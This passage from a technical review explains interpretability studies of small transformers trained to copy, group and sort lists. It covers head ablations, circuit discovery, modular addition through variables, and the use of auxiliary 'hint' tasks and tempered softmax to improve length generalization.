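Li and McClelland also trained individual networks on all six tasks at once: copying, reversing, grouping by shape or color, and sorting by shape or color. In the best of these networks, most heads serve several tasks, and the first layer can work largely without the attention to other items of the same shape that was typical of the single-task sorting networks.

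### The task token

The input starts with a task token that specifies the rule, followed by the items and their labels, and then the end token. The network has to repeat the task token and then produce the items in the right order. Because the task token comes first, the causal mask lets every later position attend to it, including the positions of the input items. The network can therefore represent the same blue circle differently when it has to copy the list than when it has to sort it.

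Li and McClelland designed the network so that the attention layers would do any computation that depends on the task. An item's embedding contains no information about the task, and an MLP works on one position at a time, so an MLP's output can depend on the task only after attention has brought that information to the item's position.

The training lists were the same as in the single-task experiments, but each list had six correct outputs, one for each task. Training lasted 38,000 updates instead of 32,000. If all tasks were equally common, each got the equivalent of about 6,300 updates, a fifth of what a single-task network received. The learning rate was five times higher, and the embeddings had 192 numbers instead of 128.

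The best six-task design nearly matched the single-task networks. On lists of 26 to 50 items, [1,4] networks sorted by shape with an item accuracy of 99.68% and a label accuracy of 98.40%, both within a tenth of a percentage point of the figures for the [1,1] networks that learned only this task. The six-task networks were wider and had more heads, so the comparison doesn't show that they could learn the other five tasks without extra capacity, but learning those tasks clearly did not stop them from sorting well.

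### Where the heads sit

A [1,1] network was enough for one sorting task but not for all six. Li and McClelland then added heads to the first layer, to the second layer, or to both, while keeping the number of learnable parameters roughly constant. The table gives average item and label accuracy over all six tasks on the longer lists.

| Heads ($n$) | [n,1]: item / label (%) | [1,n]: item / label (%) | [n,n]: item / label (%) |
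|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.38 / 87.21 | same design | same design |
| 2 | 69.45 / 79.95 | 96.06 / 95.48 | 97.04 / 96.46 |
| 3 | 68.05 / 78.35 | 98.65 / 97.37 | 98.55 / 97.98 |
| 4 | 77.86 / 86.53 | 99.40 / 99.21 | 98.79 / 98.68 |
| 6 | 97.76 / 97.52 | 99.29 / 99.12 | 99.11 / 99.17 |

Adding a second head to the second layer raised item accuracy from 83% to 96%. One to three extra heads in the first layer didn't help. Extra first-layer heads also didn't add much once the second layer had several. A network with one head in the first layer and four in the second ([1,4]) did at least as well as one with four in each ([4,4]), though the gap is within the variation between seeds.

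Item accuracy varied widely between seeds for [2,1], [3,1] and [4,1], with standard deviations of 18 to 22 percentage points. For the four [4,1] networks, the mean and standard deviation imply that the best scored at least 89% and the worst at most 67%. With four seeds and this much variation, the lower average for [2,1] than for [1,1] could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that a second first-layer head makes a network worse. Item accuracy varied much less in the designs with several second-layer heads, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

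The [6,1] networks are an exception. All four runs learned the tasks well, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 points in item accuracy, so one second-layer head can be enough. They were still less accurate than the [1,6] networks, which have the same number of heads, especially on labels in the sorting tasks (about 94% against 98%). It is unclear why networks with six first-layer heads succeeded when those with four were unreliable. The gain is probably not luck, because if each [6,1] run had only an even chance of succeeding, all four would succeed one time in 16.

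### Two ways to fail

The averages over all tasks also combine two different kinds of failure, which become visible when copying and sorting are listed separately.

| Design | Copy: item / label (%) | Sort by shape: item / label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| [2,1] | 57.93 / 97.66 | 79.94 / 62.76 |
| [4,1] | 72.01 / 98.48 | 83.99 / 76.69 |
| [6,1] | 98.50 / 99.61 | 98.03 / 94.17 |
| [1,4] | 99.46 / 99.85 | 99.68 / 98.40 |

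The weaker networks often chose the wrong item when sorting, as their low label accuracy indicates. When copying, they almost always produced the right label but got many of the features wrong. They must have identified the next item in the list, because adding one to the current label would give the right label only about three quarters of the time in lists of this length.

This is an extreme form of a bias that Li and McClelland describe in their journal version, which favors information that guides attention. Copying needs labels to guide attention, while the features only have to be preserved until the end, and the weaker networks often lost them. The [1,4] networks still show the bias. They were slightly better at labels than features when they copied, reversed or grouped, and better at features than labels when they sorted.

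### Why later heads may help more

Li and McClelland suggest that a narrow first layer suits these tasks because some of them group items by the same feature. There may also be a more mechanical reason, related to how a task token can change a comparison between two items.

Suppose the first-layer head puts all its weight on the task token, and leave out the first MLP and layer normalization. Every position then receives the same vector $u$, which depends only on the task. Let $M$ be the second-layer head's QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$. The score of a candidate $j$ for the current item $i$ is

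$$(x_i + u)^T M (x_j + u) = x_i^T M x_j + u^T M x_j + x_i^T M u + u^T M u$$

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, so they cancel in the softmax. The first term compares the two items but doesn't depend on the task. The task therefore affects attention only through $u^T M x_j$, which gives each candidate a bonus that is the same whatever the current item is.

Such a bonus can't switch a head from copying to sorting. Suppose the candidates are a blue circle with label 11 and a blue square with label 40, all items have the same texture, and the current item differs between two lists:

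| Current item | Next item when copying | Next item when sorting by shape |
|---|---|---|
| red circle, label 12 | blue square | blue circle |
| red square, label 3 | blue circle | blue square |

Switching from copying to sorting has to raise the circle's score relative to the square's in the first list and lower it in the second. The candidates are the same in both lists, so their bonuses change in the same way, and one head can't meet both requirements.

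The network can avoid this problem in at least two ways. The first MLP is nonlinear, so it can combine item and task before the second layer compares anything. For example, a hidden unit might add an item's shape signal to a task signal that is strongly negative for copying. Since the unit replaces negative numbers with zero, it passes on the shape when the network sorts and outputs zero when the network copies. Alternatively, one second-layer head could always compare labels while another always compares features. The task's bonus could then direct the unneeded head to a token that contributes nothing useful, such as the end token.

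The second solution requires several heads in the second layer, and extra heads in the first layer can't replace them, which would explain why [1,2] does better than [2,1]. The success of the [6,1] networks indicates that training can also find a solution with a single second-layer head, which presumably relies more on the first MLP or on richer information from the first layer. If the best networks used only the second solution, though, removing one head should make them fail at some tasks but not others.

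### Removing one head at a time

Li and McClelland tested this on their best network, which had the [1,4] design. They set all of one head's attention weights to zero, left the other heads unchanged, and measured accuracy on each task.

Most heads mattered for several tasks, and none was strongly specialized for one. The four second-layer heads couldn't provide a separate one for each of the six tasks, but the overlap also counts against a clean split between heads that compare labels and heads that compare features. Removing a head affected item and label predictions about equally, so the heads didn't specialize in reading out either features or labels.

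One head seemed redundant because removing it made little difference to any task under teacher forcing. Li and McClelland then write that "it significantly improved accuracy under rollout", where "it" could mean either the head or its removal. If the head improves accuracy, it may help the network continue sensibly after a mistake, which the network never has to do under teacher forcing. If removing the head improves accuracy, the head interferes with this. The first reading fits better with their finding that designs with more heads learned at similar rates under teacher forcing but did much better under rollout. On either reading, the head affects accuracy under rollout, so accuracy under teacher forcing isn't enough to call a head redundant.

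The six-task networks predicted the final end token perfectly under teacher forcing but less accurately under rollout. This is probably because the network detects the end when no input item is left to output. After it skips or repeats an item, its output no longer accounts for the whole list.

### Keeping only the task token and the next item

In a second experiment, Li and McClelland removed attention by token instead of by head. They kept only the attention to the task token in the first layer and to the item that should come next in the second. The network still largely succeeded at the two grouping tasks and the two sorting tasks.

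The result is surprising because the first head in the single-task sorting networks attended mainly to items of the current shape. In the six-task network, the first layer could give every item the same information about the task and none about any other item. Li and McClelland conclude that the network relied heavily on the task token to put the items in context.

With attention to every other item deleted, the second layer couldn't pass on the wrong item's features, so the test can't fully establish that this layer finds the next item without the first layer's help. It still gives some evidence, because the deletion happens after the softmax and the remaining weight isn't rescaled. Suppose the restricted first layer had left the second unable to tell the next item from nine others, so that each received a tenth of the attention. After the deletion, the next item's features would reach the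 readout at a tenth of their usual strength. Since accuracy stayed high, the second layer probably still gave the next item a good share of its attention. A more direct test would restrict only the first layer and leave the second layer's attention unrestricted.

As the previous section explained, a single head with additive scores and no information about the rest of the group can't always favor the correct next item. The first MLP is the most obvious way around this limit. Several second-layer heads may also help, if each outputs a different candidate and the last MLP selects among them.

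The first layer can thus contribute differently to the same sorting task in the single-task and six-task networks. How a network divides a task between its layers therefore depends on the task, on what else the network has to learn and probably on its design, since the two experiments differ in both of the latter. The six-task network had four heads in its second layer, while the single-task networks had one. Training a [1,4] network only on sorting by shape would separate the two influences. If its first layer still gathered items of the current shape, the other five tasks would be the likely cause of the change.

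### A head that looks ahead to the next group

The six-task network still had some division of labor among the four heads of its second layer. One of them consistently attended to the first item of the next group in all four grouping and sorting tasks. For example, while the network was producing circles, this head already attended to the square that would start the next group.

Which item that is depends on the task. Take the input blue square, blue circle, red square, red circle, all with the same texture:

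| Task | Output | First item of the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Group by shape | blue circle, red circle, blue square, red square | blue square |
| Group by color | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | blue square |
| Sort by shape | red circle, blue circle, red square, blue square | red square |
| Sort by color | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | blue circle |

The head has to combine two criteria to find the right item. The task determines whether the next group is a shape or a color, and whether the group's first item is the one with the smallest label or the one with the lowest remaining features. The head's weights are the same for every task, so the difference must come from the vectors it reads, which already contain information about the task.

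Removing this head reduced accuracy on all four tasks, under both teacher forcing and rollout. The head also helps at steps that don't begin a new group. If one head always supplies the start of the next group and another supplies the next item in the current group, the last MLP only has to select between them.

This finding is in tension with the token experiment. That experiment deleted the look-ahead head's attention to the next group except at steps where the next output started a group, yet accuracy remained largely intact. The two results are compatible if the head mainly supplies the right item at those steps. They are also compatible if its proposal helps settle close decisions in the middle of a group, because the token experiment left no such decisions.

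### Similar tasks have similar embeddings

The network learns a vector for each task token, and Li and McClelland compared these vectors. The vector for copying was similar to those for reversing and for both grouping tasks, all of which depend on the labels. The two sorting tasks, which depend on features, had very similar vectors. The vector for grouping by shape also resembled the one for sorting by shape, and the same was true for color. The input does not encode these relationships, since each task token has its own unit.

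If the first-layer head attends fully to the task token, the vector it adds to each item is a linear function of the task embedding. Tasks with similar embeddings then change the items in similar ways, so the second layer could treat those tasks alike. The similarities are consistent with shared computation, but they don't measure it. Copying and reversing have similar embeddings but require the network to move through the labels in opposite directions, so the difference between their embeddings must have a large effect somewhere in the network. The embeddings must also differ enough for the network to repeat the correct task token at the start of its output.

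### Clusters and rings

To see how the task changes the network's representations of the items, Li and McClelland plotted the average vector for each combination of shape and color in each layer.

After the first layer, the same items clustered by shape when the network grouped by shape and by color when it grouped by color. They were not consistently arranged by the other feature in either layer. Li and McClelland think this is because the labels determine the order within a group. The plots could not have shown the labels' role directly, because they average over items with different labels.

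In the two sorting tasks, the items again formed clusters by the main feature after the first layer, but each cluster now had internal structure. When the network sorted by shape, the colors within each shape formed a ring. After the second layer, the items in every cluster were spread along the secondary feature in the same way, so the same rule for stepping from one color to the next works in every shape group. According to the journal version, the first layer also tends to help the second share computation across related tasks.

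The rings may have a simpler origin than their shape suggests. For the bell-shaped code from the previous section, with a spread of 1, the first two principal components place the five values at these coordinates:

| Place in the order | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| 4 | −0.53 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.69 | 0.40 |

The points lie on a horseshoe, although the values are ordered along a line with two ends. A ring-like arrangement can therefore arise just because neighboring values have similar vectors, so it isn't evidence that the network treats color as circular or performs a rotation.

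The clusters and rings were clearer in networks with one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. Li and McClelland suggest that when the second layer has more capacity for flexible processing, the first layer can learn a simpler encoding that serves both grouping and sorting. The plots can't show whether the second layer depends on this encoding. One could test this by replacing the input items' vectors with those they would have under another task, while leaving the current position's vector unchanged. If the network uses the encoding of the input items to select the next item, its choices should shift toward those for the other task.

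### Selecting a function and carrying it out

Li and McClelland tested only tasks that also appeared in training. Their experiments show that tasks can share parts, but not that a network can combine familiar parts to perform a new task. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues studied this ability in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2024). Each of their inputs begins with five task tokens, which name functions for the network to apply one after another to a short string. Some functions replace each symbol with another, and others rearrange the string.

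Each of the five places in the chain had four functions of its own, plus a shared identity function that leaves the string unchanged. If each function stays in its own place, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible chains. If any function can appear anywhere, there are $21^5$, or about 4 million. Transformers trained on a small number of chains could perform many chains they had never seen. They did better when they wrote out the result of each step before continuing. But when the training data always put functions in a particular order, the networks failed on some chains in a different order.

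Ramesh and colleagues infer that attention selects the task token and the MLPs carry out the corresponding function. They base this on attention maps and on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a layer's vectors. The first layer of Li and McClelland's six-task network also attended to the task token. But the MLPs in that network can't copy, group or sort on their own, because an MLP can replace one symbol with another but can't fetch an item from elsewhere in the list. For these tasks, the second attention layer has to do at least the fetching.

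### Overlapping circuits for related tasks

Li and McClelland measured sharing one head at a time, but it can also be measured more finely, at the level of neurons. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a much larger transformer, with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and about 58 million parameters, on ten string-editing tasks. These included copying, reversing, echo, which repeats the last symbol, and swap, which exchanges the first and last symbols. The network got more than 95% of examples right on each task that takes a single input string.

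For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce the full network's predictions. They froze the network's weights and gave every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. With $z$ as the neuron's normal output and $\tilde{z}$ as a fixed replacement, the network then used

$$m z + (1 - m)\tilde{z}$$

Training adjusted the masks to keep the predictions close to the original ones, while a penalty on the sum of the masks pushed them toward 0. The procedure gradually forced each mask to either 0 or 1, and the neurons with a mask of 1 formed the circuit. To check the method, Mondorf and colleagues applied it to networks with known circuits. They wrote RASP programs for four of the tasks and compiled them into transformer weights with Tracr. The method recovered every neuron in these circuits.

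The circuits were compared by measuring their overlap and by running one task's circuit on a different task. Overlap was measured both as a share of all the neurons in either circuit and as a share of the smaller circuit. If a circuit of 100 neurons shares 80 with a circuit of 400, the overlap is 19% by the first measure and 80% by the second. The second measure is more useful when one task may contain another. Circuits for related tasks overlapped noticeably, and the circuits for echo, swap and repeating a whole string also worked well on copying.

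Similar outputs can make such results look better than they are. Copy and echo produce the same output until the last symbol, so a circuit that can only copy would score well on most of an echo sequence. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored the circuits only at positions where the two tasks require different outputs.

Another concern is that their main results use mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's output with its average over examples of one task. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 at every position when the task is to reverse and 0 when it is to copy. Its average over the reversing examples is 2, so replacing it changes nothing, and the penalty removes it from the circuit. The circuit for reversing can then omit the neurons that later layers use to identify the task. When the researchers run this circuit on copying, they keep the averages from reversing, so the neuron still outputs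 2. A poor result might therefore come from this leftover task signal instead of a real difference between the circuits. Mondorf and colleagues also report results with zeros in place of averages, which would not preserve the signal.

Finally, the researchers used set operations to combine circuits. A union, for instance, keeps every neuron that belongs to either circuit. Some of the combined circuits accounted for the network's behavior on tasks that the original circuits did not cover. This is evidence that the circuits are reusable parts, but because the researchers combined them, the experiment doesn't show how a network learns to do so during training.

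### Adding numbers through variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, followed that process in a network small enough to analyze piece by piece. It had two layers with one attention head each and no MLP in the first layer. Each input assigns numbers to variables and then gives a sum to compute, as in "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", where the answer is 36. Addition is modulo 59, so a total of 60 becomes 1. Either operand can be a number or a variable. The actual inputs put the plus sign before the operands and end with an equals sign, where the network outputs the answer.

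The trained network handles the example as follows:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, so the position of 17 also receives b. The equals sign attends to both operands and receives b and 19.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the position of 17, because both now contain b. It also attends to the 19.
3. The second layer's OV circuit delivers the sum of the vectors for 17 and 19 to the MLP, which computes 36.

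The first two steps are a variant of the induction head that passes the 17 to the MLP instead of copying it to the output, as an ordinary induction head would. If the input contains 17+19 directly, the second layer attends to the two numbers and the MLP receives almost the same vector as before, so the network uses one adding circuit for both kinds of input.

Exoo and colleagues tested that circuit in isolation. They added the second layer's OV vectors for two numbers, passed the result straight to the MLP, and read out the answer without using any attention. This gave the right sum for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). Li and McClelland's ablations show that several tasks depend on the same heads. This test goes further by showing what the shared part computes and that it works without the rest.

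The adding circuit uses waves, as in earlier studies of modular addition. For operands $n$ and $m$, the input to a hidden unit closely matches

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}n + \alpha\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{59}m + \beta\right)$$

where $k$ is a whole number and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. A nonlinear function can turn this into information about the total. Squaring it, for example, produces a term proportional to the cosine of $2\pi k(n+m)/59 + \alpha + \beta$, which depends only on $n + m$ and repeats every 59 steps, as modular addition requires.

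To test whether the network could combine its skills in new ways, Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the number pairs from the training data in every form. If 1+3 was missing, so was c+3 with c=1. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two operand positions. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on missing pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions.

The network learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply, as the first layer began to attend to both operands and the second learned to match variables. Accuracy on sums with variables in unfamiliar positions lagged until about step 15,000, mainly because the network handled the variable b poorly in one of the two positions. In a second training run, the same two jumps in accuracy occurred at different times, and a different variable caused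 the delay.

This order suggests how sharing can arise. By the time the network began to use variables reliably, it already had a circuit that could add any two numbers delivered to it, so it only had to learn to deliver the numbers assigned to the variables. A second adding circuit would have brought no benefit. A simplified mathematical model supports this account, because when the adding circuit is already in place, the first training update to the second layer's QK circuit mainly strengthens the match between a variable and its assigned number.

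Sharing also depended on the data. The network needed to train on about a quarter of all number pairs to generalize to the rest, and on roughly one sum with two variables for every five sums with none. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, so it doesn't show how often other starting weights would lead to the same circuit.

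## Teaching a sorting network one of its sub-steps

Exoo and colleagues' network first learned to add plain numbers and then reused that circuit for sums with variables. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, tried to bring about this kind of sharing deliberately. They trained networks to sort and to do an easier, related task at the same time, which they call task hinting. With a well-chosen hint task, a two-layer network trained only on lists of up to 20 numbers could sort most lists of 100.

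### The baseline without a hint

Each list consists of random whole numbers from 1 to 100, and numbers can repeat. The training lists have 2 to 20 numbers, but 80% of them have at most five, to imitate the shortage of long examples in real data. After a separator, the network outputs the sorted list one number at a time. Awasthi and Gupta gave the network 16 attention heads and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They left out position encodings, and including them had given similar or worse results in their experiments. An output counts as correct only if the whole list is right, so accuracy can be near zero even when a network gets most numbers right.

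All the networks sorted lists of the training lengths perfectly. More training data and extra layers helped with longer lists, but only up to a point. Increasing a two-layer network's training set from 1 million to 160 million lists raised its accuracy on lists of 50 from 64% to nearly 90%, but its accuracy on lists of 100 stayed below 1%. With 1 million training lists, four layers did better than two on lists of 50, but eight and twelve did no better than four, and no depth reached 1% on lists of 100.

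### Adding the successor task

In the successor task, the network reads a list, the separator and one number from the list, and must output that number's successor. For the list 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 and the number 4, the answer is 5. Training alternates between this task and sorting. The two tasks share every layer but have separate readouts.

Awasthi and Gupta split the training set equally between the two tasks, so the network with the hint was trained on fewer lists to sort than the network without it. The successor task also used lists of at most 20 numbers. The gain therefore cannot be explained by extra data or longer lists.

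These are the accuracies of two-layer networks on lists of 100, with 160 million training examples:

| Training | Ordinary lists | 10% of lists with extra repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 0.0% | close to 0% |
| Sorting and successor task | 52.4% | 92.6% |

The best result depends on both changes. Awasthi and Gupta made lists with extra repeats by choosing half as many different numbers as the list had places, then filling each place at random from that set. Such a 20-number list contains about nine different numbers on average, compared with about 18 in an ordinary list.

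The test lists suggest why this matters. A random list of 100 numbers contains only about 63 different ones, so about 37 places hold repeats, and about eight numbers appear three or more times. Most ordinary training lists have five numbers or fewer, so they give the network little practice with repeats. But the extra repeats barely helped without the successor task, so lack of practice was not the only obstacle.

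The network with the hint was also more stable on test lists in which most numbers appeared two, three, four or five times. When it made mistakes, its output was closer to the correct list in edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another.

### Why the other sub-tasks helped less

Awasthi and Gupta tried two other tasks that seem useful for sorting lists with repeats.

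| Task | Example | Correct answer | Effect on longer lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | 5, 3, 1, 4, 2, then 4 | 5 | large improvement |
| Fill | 5, 5, 5, 5, then 5 | 5, 5, 5 | marginal improvement |
| Count | 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4, the less common number | worse than no hint |

Training on all three tasks together gave mixed or even negative results. Awasthi and Gupta conjecture that an auxiliary task helps most when it matches the method the network already tends to learn. On this view, the network tends to sort by finding successors, as a one-layer network can do with distinct numbers, so the successor task strengthens a computation that is already developing. The count task trains a computation that the network would not otherwise use in that form.

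Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Every step of sorting distinct numbers, except the first, requires finding the successor of the last output, so the successor task is close to extra practice at sorting. The only important change is that the network isn't given the earlier outputs. It has to find the number after 4, for example, without having just produced 1, 2 and 3, which may discourage it from relying on them.

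The other two tasks differ from sorting in more than the computation they train. Their lists contain only one or two different numbers. In the fill task, the network can apparently get every answer right by repeating the current number, because the loss covers only the remaining copies and the network never has to stop repeating. In half of the count examples, both numbers are equally common, so neither can be named as the less common one. The comparison shows that a plausible sub-task can fail to help, but it doesn't show that the sub-task fails because it doesn't match the network's preferred method.

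### What the probes found after each layer

To find out which method a two-layer network learns when trained without any hint, Awasthi and Gupta compared the vector at each position with the embedding and unembedding vectors of every number. A match with an embedding vector shows which number the position represents as an input, while a match with an unembedding vector shows which number the network would most likely output if it were read out at that point.

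For the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, they found the following:

- **At the 43 in the input**, the vector after the first attention layer mainly represented 43 itself. The layer had copied the number that was already there.
- **At the separator**, the vector after the first attention layer pointed most strongly to 5 as the prediction. This layer had already found the minimum, though with some noise.
- **At the 43 in the output**, the vector after the second attention layer pointed to both 43 and 78. The last MLP then reduced or removed the signal for 43, which left 78 as the answer.

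The same pattern appeared consistently on other inputs. The network seems to find the minimum first and then each successor in turn, with the last MLP correcting a tendency to repeat the current number.

These probes are more informative than a classifier trained to detect any information about the answer in a layer. They use the same unembedding vectors as the network's readout, so a signal for 78 after the second attention layer directly favors 78 in the output unless the last MLP changes it. But the probes don't show how the second layer computed 78 or what information from the first layer it depended on. The embedding and unembedding vectors together span only 206 of the network's 1,024 dimensions, and the first layer could pass on information in the others.

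Gatmiry and colleagues note that the successor signal after the second attention layer resembles their two-stage solution, which needs both attention layers to sort. Awasthi and Gupta did not remove either layer to test whether their network also needs both, but their lists contain repeats. If Gatmiry and colleagues are right that one attention layer without position encodings cannot sort such lists, the repeats are a reason to expect this network to use its second attention layer, and that reason does not apply to a network sorting distinct numbers.

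### How two layers can handle repeats

The signal for the current number is unwanted in a list of distinct numbers, but it is the right answer when another copy remains. Awasthi and Gupta wrote out weights for a two-layer network, with two heads in each layer, that makes this choice correctly:

1. The first layer gives each number in the input a positive marker for its value and each number in the output a negative one. It can tell them apart because only positions after the separator can attend to it.
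2. In the second layer, one head attends equally to every copy of the current number, in both the input and the output, and averages their markers. The average is positive if a copy remains and zero if none does.
3. The other second-layer head finds the successor and adds a weaker signal for it.
4. The last MLP removes a leftover signal for the current number that is present whether or not any copies remain. The readout then picks the stronger of the two remaining signals.

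If the input list is 4, 4, 7, then after the first 4 in the output, the markers for 4 are +1, +1 and −1, which average 1/3. The network outputs 4 again if the signal for 7 is weaker than 1/3. After the second 4, the markers cancel and the network outputs 7. The network only needs to detect whether the input contains more copies of a number than the output, not how many copies there are.

When a number has $k$ copies and one copy remains, the average is $1/(2k-1)$, so the successor's signal must be weaker than that. The published proof treats this average as a plain difference and allows a successor signal of up to 1/2, which would fail even for 4, 4, 7. A smaller signal appears to fix the problem.

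The construction's size depends on how many different numbers there are, not on the length of the list, although longer lists need greater numerical precision. The construction shows that two layers can perform the method. But Awasthi and Gupta designed it to reproduce what they had seen in the probes, so its agreement with the probes is not independent evidence that the trained network works this way.

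### Keeping attention sharp on longer lists

The construction also requires attention scores to grow with the length of the list. Suppose the correct number scores 5 points above every other number. It receives 89% of the attention in a list of 20, but only 60% in a list of 100. Multiplying every score by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the list's length counteracts this drop. If the factor is 1 for a list of 20, it is about 1.54 for a list of 100, and the correct number's share in the longer list becomes 96%.

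Awasthi and Gupta call this a tempered softmax. They let each attention layer learn its own constant of proportionality, then trained two-layer networks on 160 million ordinary examples:

| Training | Length | Standard softmax | Tempered softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 50 | 89% | 99.4% |
| Sorting only | 100 | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| Sorting and successor task | 50 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Sorting and successor task | 100 | 52.4% | 64.8% |

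With only 1 million training lists and no hint, the tempered softmax raised accuracy on lists of 100 from 0% to 42%. A network can therefore get much of the benefit without practicing the successor task. Tempering added less when the network already had the hint, perhaps because the hint works partly by teaching the network to separate the correct number more sharply from the other candidates, though Awasthi and Gupta did not measure this.

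### What the gain shows and what the probes show

The improvement from 0% to 52.4% shows that the successor task changes what the network learns. By itself, it doesn't show that a network trained without that task sorts by finding successors. An auxiliary task could help by leading the network to learn a method it would not otherwise have learned, or by improving number comparisons that several methods use.

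Awasthi and Gupta first used probes to examine a network trained only to sort. They then compared networks with and without the successor hint on lists of up to 500 numbers. The hint made the expected signals more reliable, both for the minimum after the first attention layer and for the successor after the second, especially on lists longer than those used in training. Together, these results suggest that the hint strengthened an existing method instead of introducing a new one.

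The network got better at finding the minimum even though the successor task never requires it. The loss for that task covers only the answer to the successor question, not the prediction at the separator, so the improvement must have come through shared weights, perhaps through better comparisons between numbers. Since a hint can improve a step that it doesn't directly train, a gain in overall accuracy doesn't show precisely which step was weak.

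A task also doesn't necessarily make a good hint just because it is a step in the textbook method. Awasthi and Gupta trained four-layer networks to add 1 to numbers of up to 10 digits, using the carries as the hint. Carrying is essential to the usual way of adding, but the hint raised accuracy on 15-digit numbers only from 41% to 47.7%, while the tempered softmax without the hint reached 62.1%. This hint helped much less than the successor task had helped with sorting.

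A stronger test of the conjecture would apply the successor hint to a network that sorts by another method. One candidate is Qi and Zhong's all-at-once network, which adds up contributions from the whole list without finding a successor. If the hint helps because it matches the sorting method, it should help that network less.

### Choosing auxiliary tasks since 2023

Awasthi and Gupta acknowledged as a limitation that they had no general way to choose a good hint in advance. Awasthi, Gupta and Kumar (2025) address this in *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks* with a theory that derives auxiliary tasks from the structure of the main task. They prove that, under stated assumptions, a network that does well enough on both the main and auxiliary tasks will also generalize to longer sequences. Training on these tasks significantly improved results on several problems, including sorting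 and reversing. The guarantee concerns performance, so it can hold whatever mechanism the network uses.

Other researchers have used auxiliary tasks with longer inputs than the main task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) simultaneously trained six-layer transformers to copy strings of up to 16 characters and to find the character that follows a repeated substring in strings of up to 32. These networks could copy strings much longer than 16 characters, while networks trained only on copying could not. Replacing the substring task with reversing longer strings did not have this effect, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. Transfer was greater when the two tasks used the same attention heads, but this correlation does not show that sharing heads caused the transfer.

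Results also varied noticeably across five random seeds on the same data in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Awasthi and Gupta report single accuracies with no spread across seeds, so it is unclear how reliably their training procedure would reach 92.6%.

Researchers can also supervise the intermediate steps. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) trained a network on complete runs of insertion sort, including the intermediate states, using lists of 16 numbers. The learned procedure also worked on lists of 64 and 128, but it generalized reliably only with an additional training objective for one part of the network. The researchers chose the algorithm and trained the network to follow it, so its success is weak evidence of which algorithm a network would learn from sorted lists alone.

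## Two solutions to the same sorting task

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer network only on sorted lists, from many random starting weights, and found that it learns to sort in one of two ways depending on those weights. Both work perfectly on random lists of the training length, but only one keeps working on much longer lists.

### Removing the second attention layer

Each network has two layers, one attention head per layer and no position encoding. A training list contains $K$ distinct whole numbers, usually 16, chosen at random from 1 to $N$. Gatmiry and colleagues generated 4,096 new lists for each of 60,000 training steps, about 246 million in total. The networks reached 100% accuracy early, and the rest of training brought the loss close to zero. All the networks trained on the same lists in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

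The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network, kept everything else, including the second MLP, and counted how many whole lists each network still sorted correctly. Nearly all the networks fell into one of two groups. Single-stage networks still sorted every list, while two-stage networks sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer instead reduced accuracy to zero in every network.

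The test counts only lists with no mistakes, so a two-stage network may still get many numbers right without its second attention layer. Most two-stage networks can still find the next number without that layer when the number is only 1 higher.

Gatmiry and colleagues also tested the intact networks on lists of every length from 2 to $N$, the maximum length without repeats. The two-stage networks sorted almost perfectly at lengths far beyond 16, but the single-stage networks did not.

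### How a single-stage network sorts

In a single-stage network, the first attention layer has to collect everything the network needs from the input list. Its head attends most strongly to the successor of the current number and less strongly to other, slightly larger numbers. At the training length, about 3.6 tokens on average receive more than 4% of its attention.

The head therefore passes on a mixture of several numbers. The network sometimes gives the right answer even when the successor does not get the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the head only selects a set of candidates, from which the two MLPs and the readout choose the output. Suppose the current number is 40 and the next larger numbers in the list are 43 and 45. Even if 45 gets 50% of the attention and 43 gets 40%, the mixture contains a clear signal for both, and the MLPs could favor 43. Qi and Zhong's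 network for distinct numbers has no MLP to correct this, so it depends more directly on which number gets the most attention.

The candidate explanation is a hypothesis, but it suggests that single-stage networks may have trouble with lists much longer than those they were trained on. On lists eight times the training length, about 8.7 tokens receive more than 4% of the attention in these networks. Choosing correctly from a mixture of nine close numbers is presumably harder than choosing from three or four, and the networks were not trained to do this.

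The second attention layer is still present in these networks, but it almost never attends to the number that the network outputs.

### Why longer lists have smaller gaps

When the range of numbers stays the same, a longer list has to pack its numbers more closely. A list of $K$ numbers from 1 to $N$ leaves out $N-K$ numbers. The omitted numbers fall into $K+1$ stretches, some of which may be empty: one below the smallest number in the list, one above the largest, and one between each pair of neighbors. By symmetry, all the stretches have the same average length. A gap is one more than the number of omitted numbers between two neighbors, so the mean gap is

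$$\frac{N-K}{K+1} + 1 = \frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

The chance that a particular gap equals 1 also has a simple form. Take any list in which, say, the third- and fourth-smallest numbers differ by 1. Delete the fourth-smallest and lower every number above it by 1. The result is a list of $K-1$ numbers from 1 to $N-1$, and every such list comes from exactly one original. Counting the lists gives

$$P(\text{gap} = 1) = \binom{N-1}{K-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{K} = \frac{K}{N}$$

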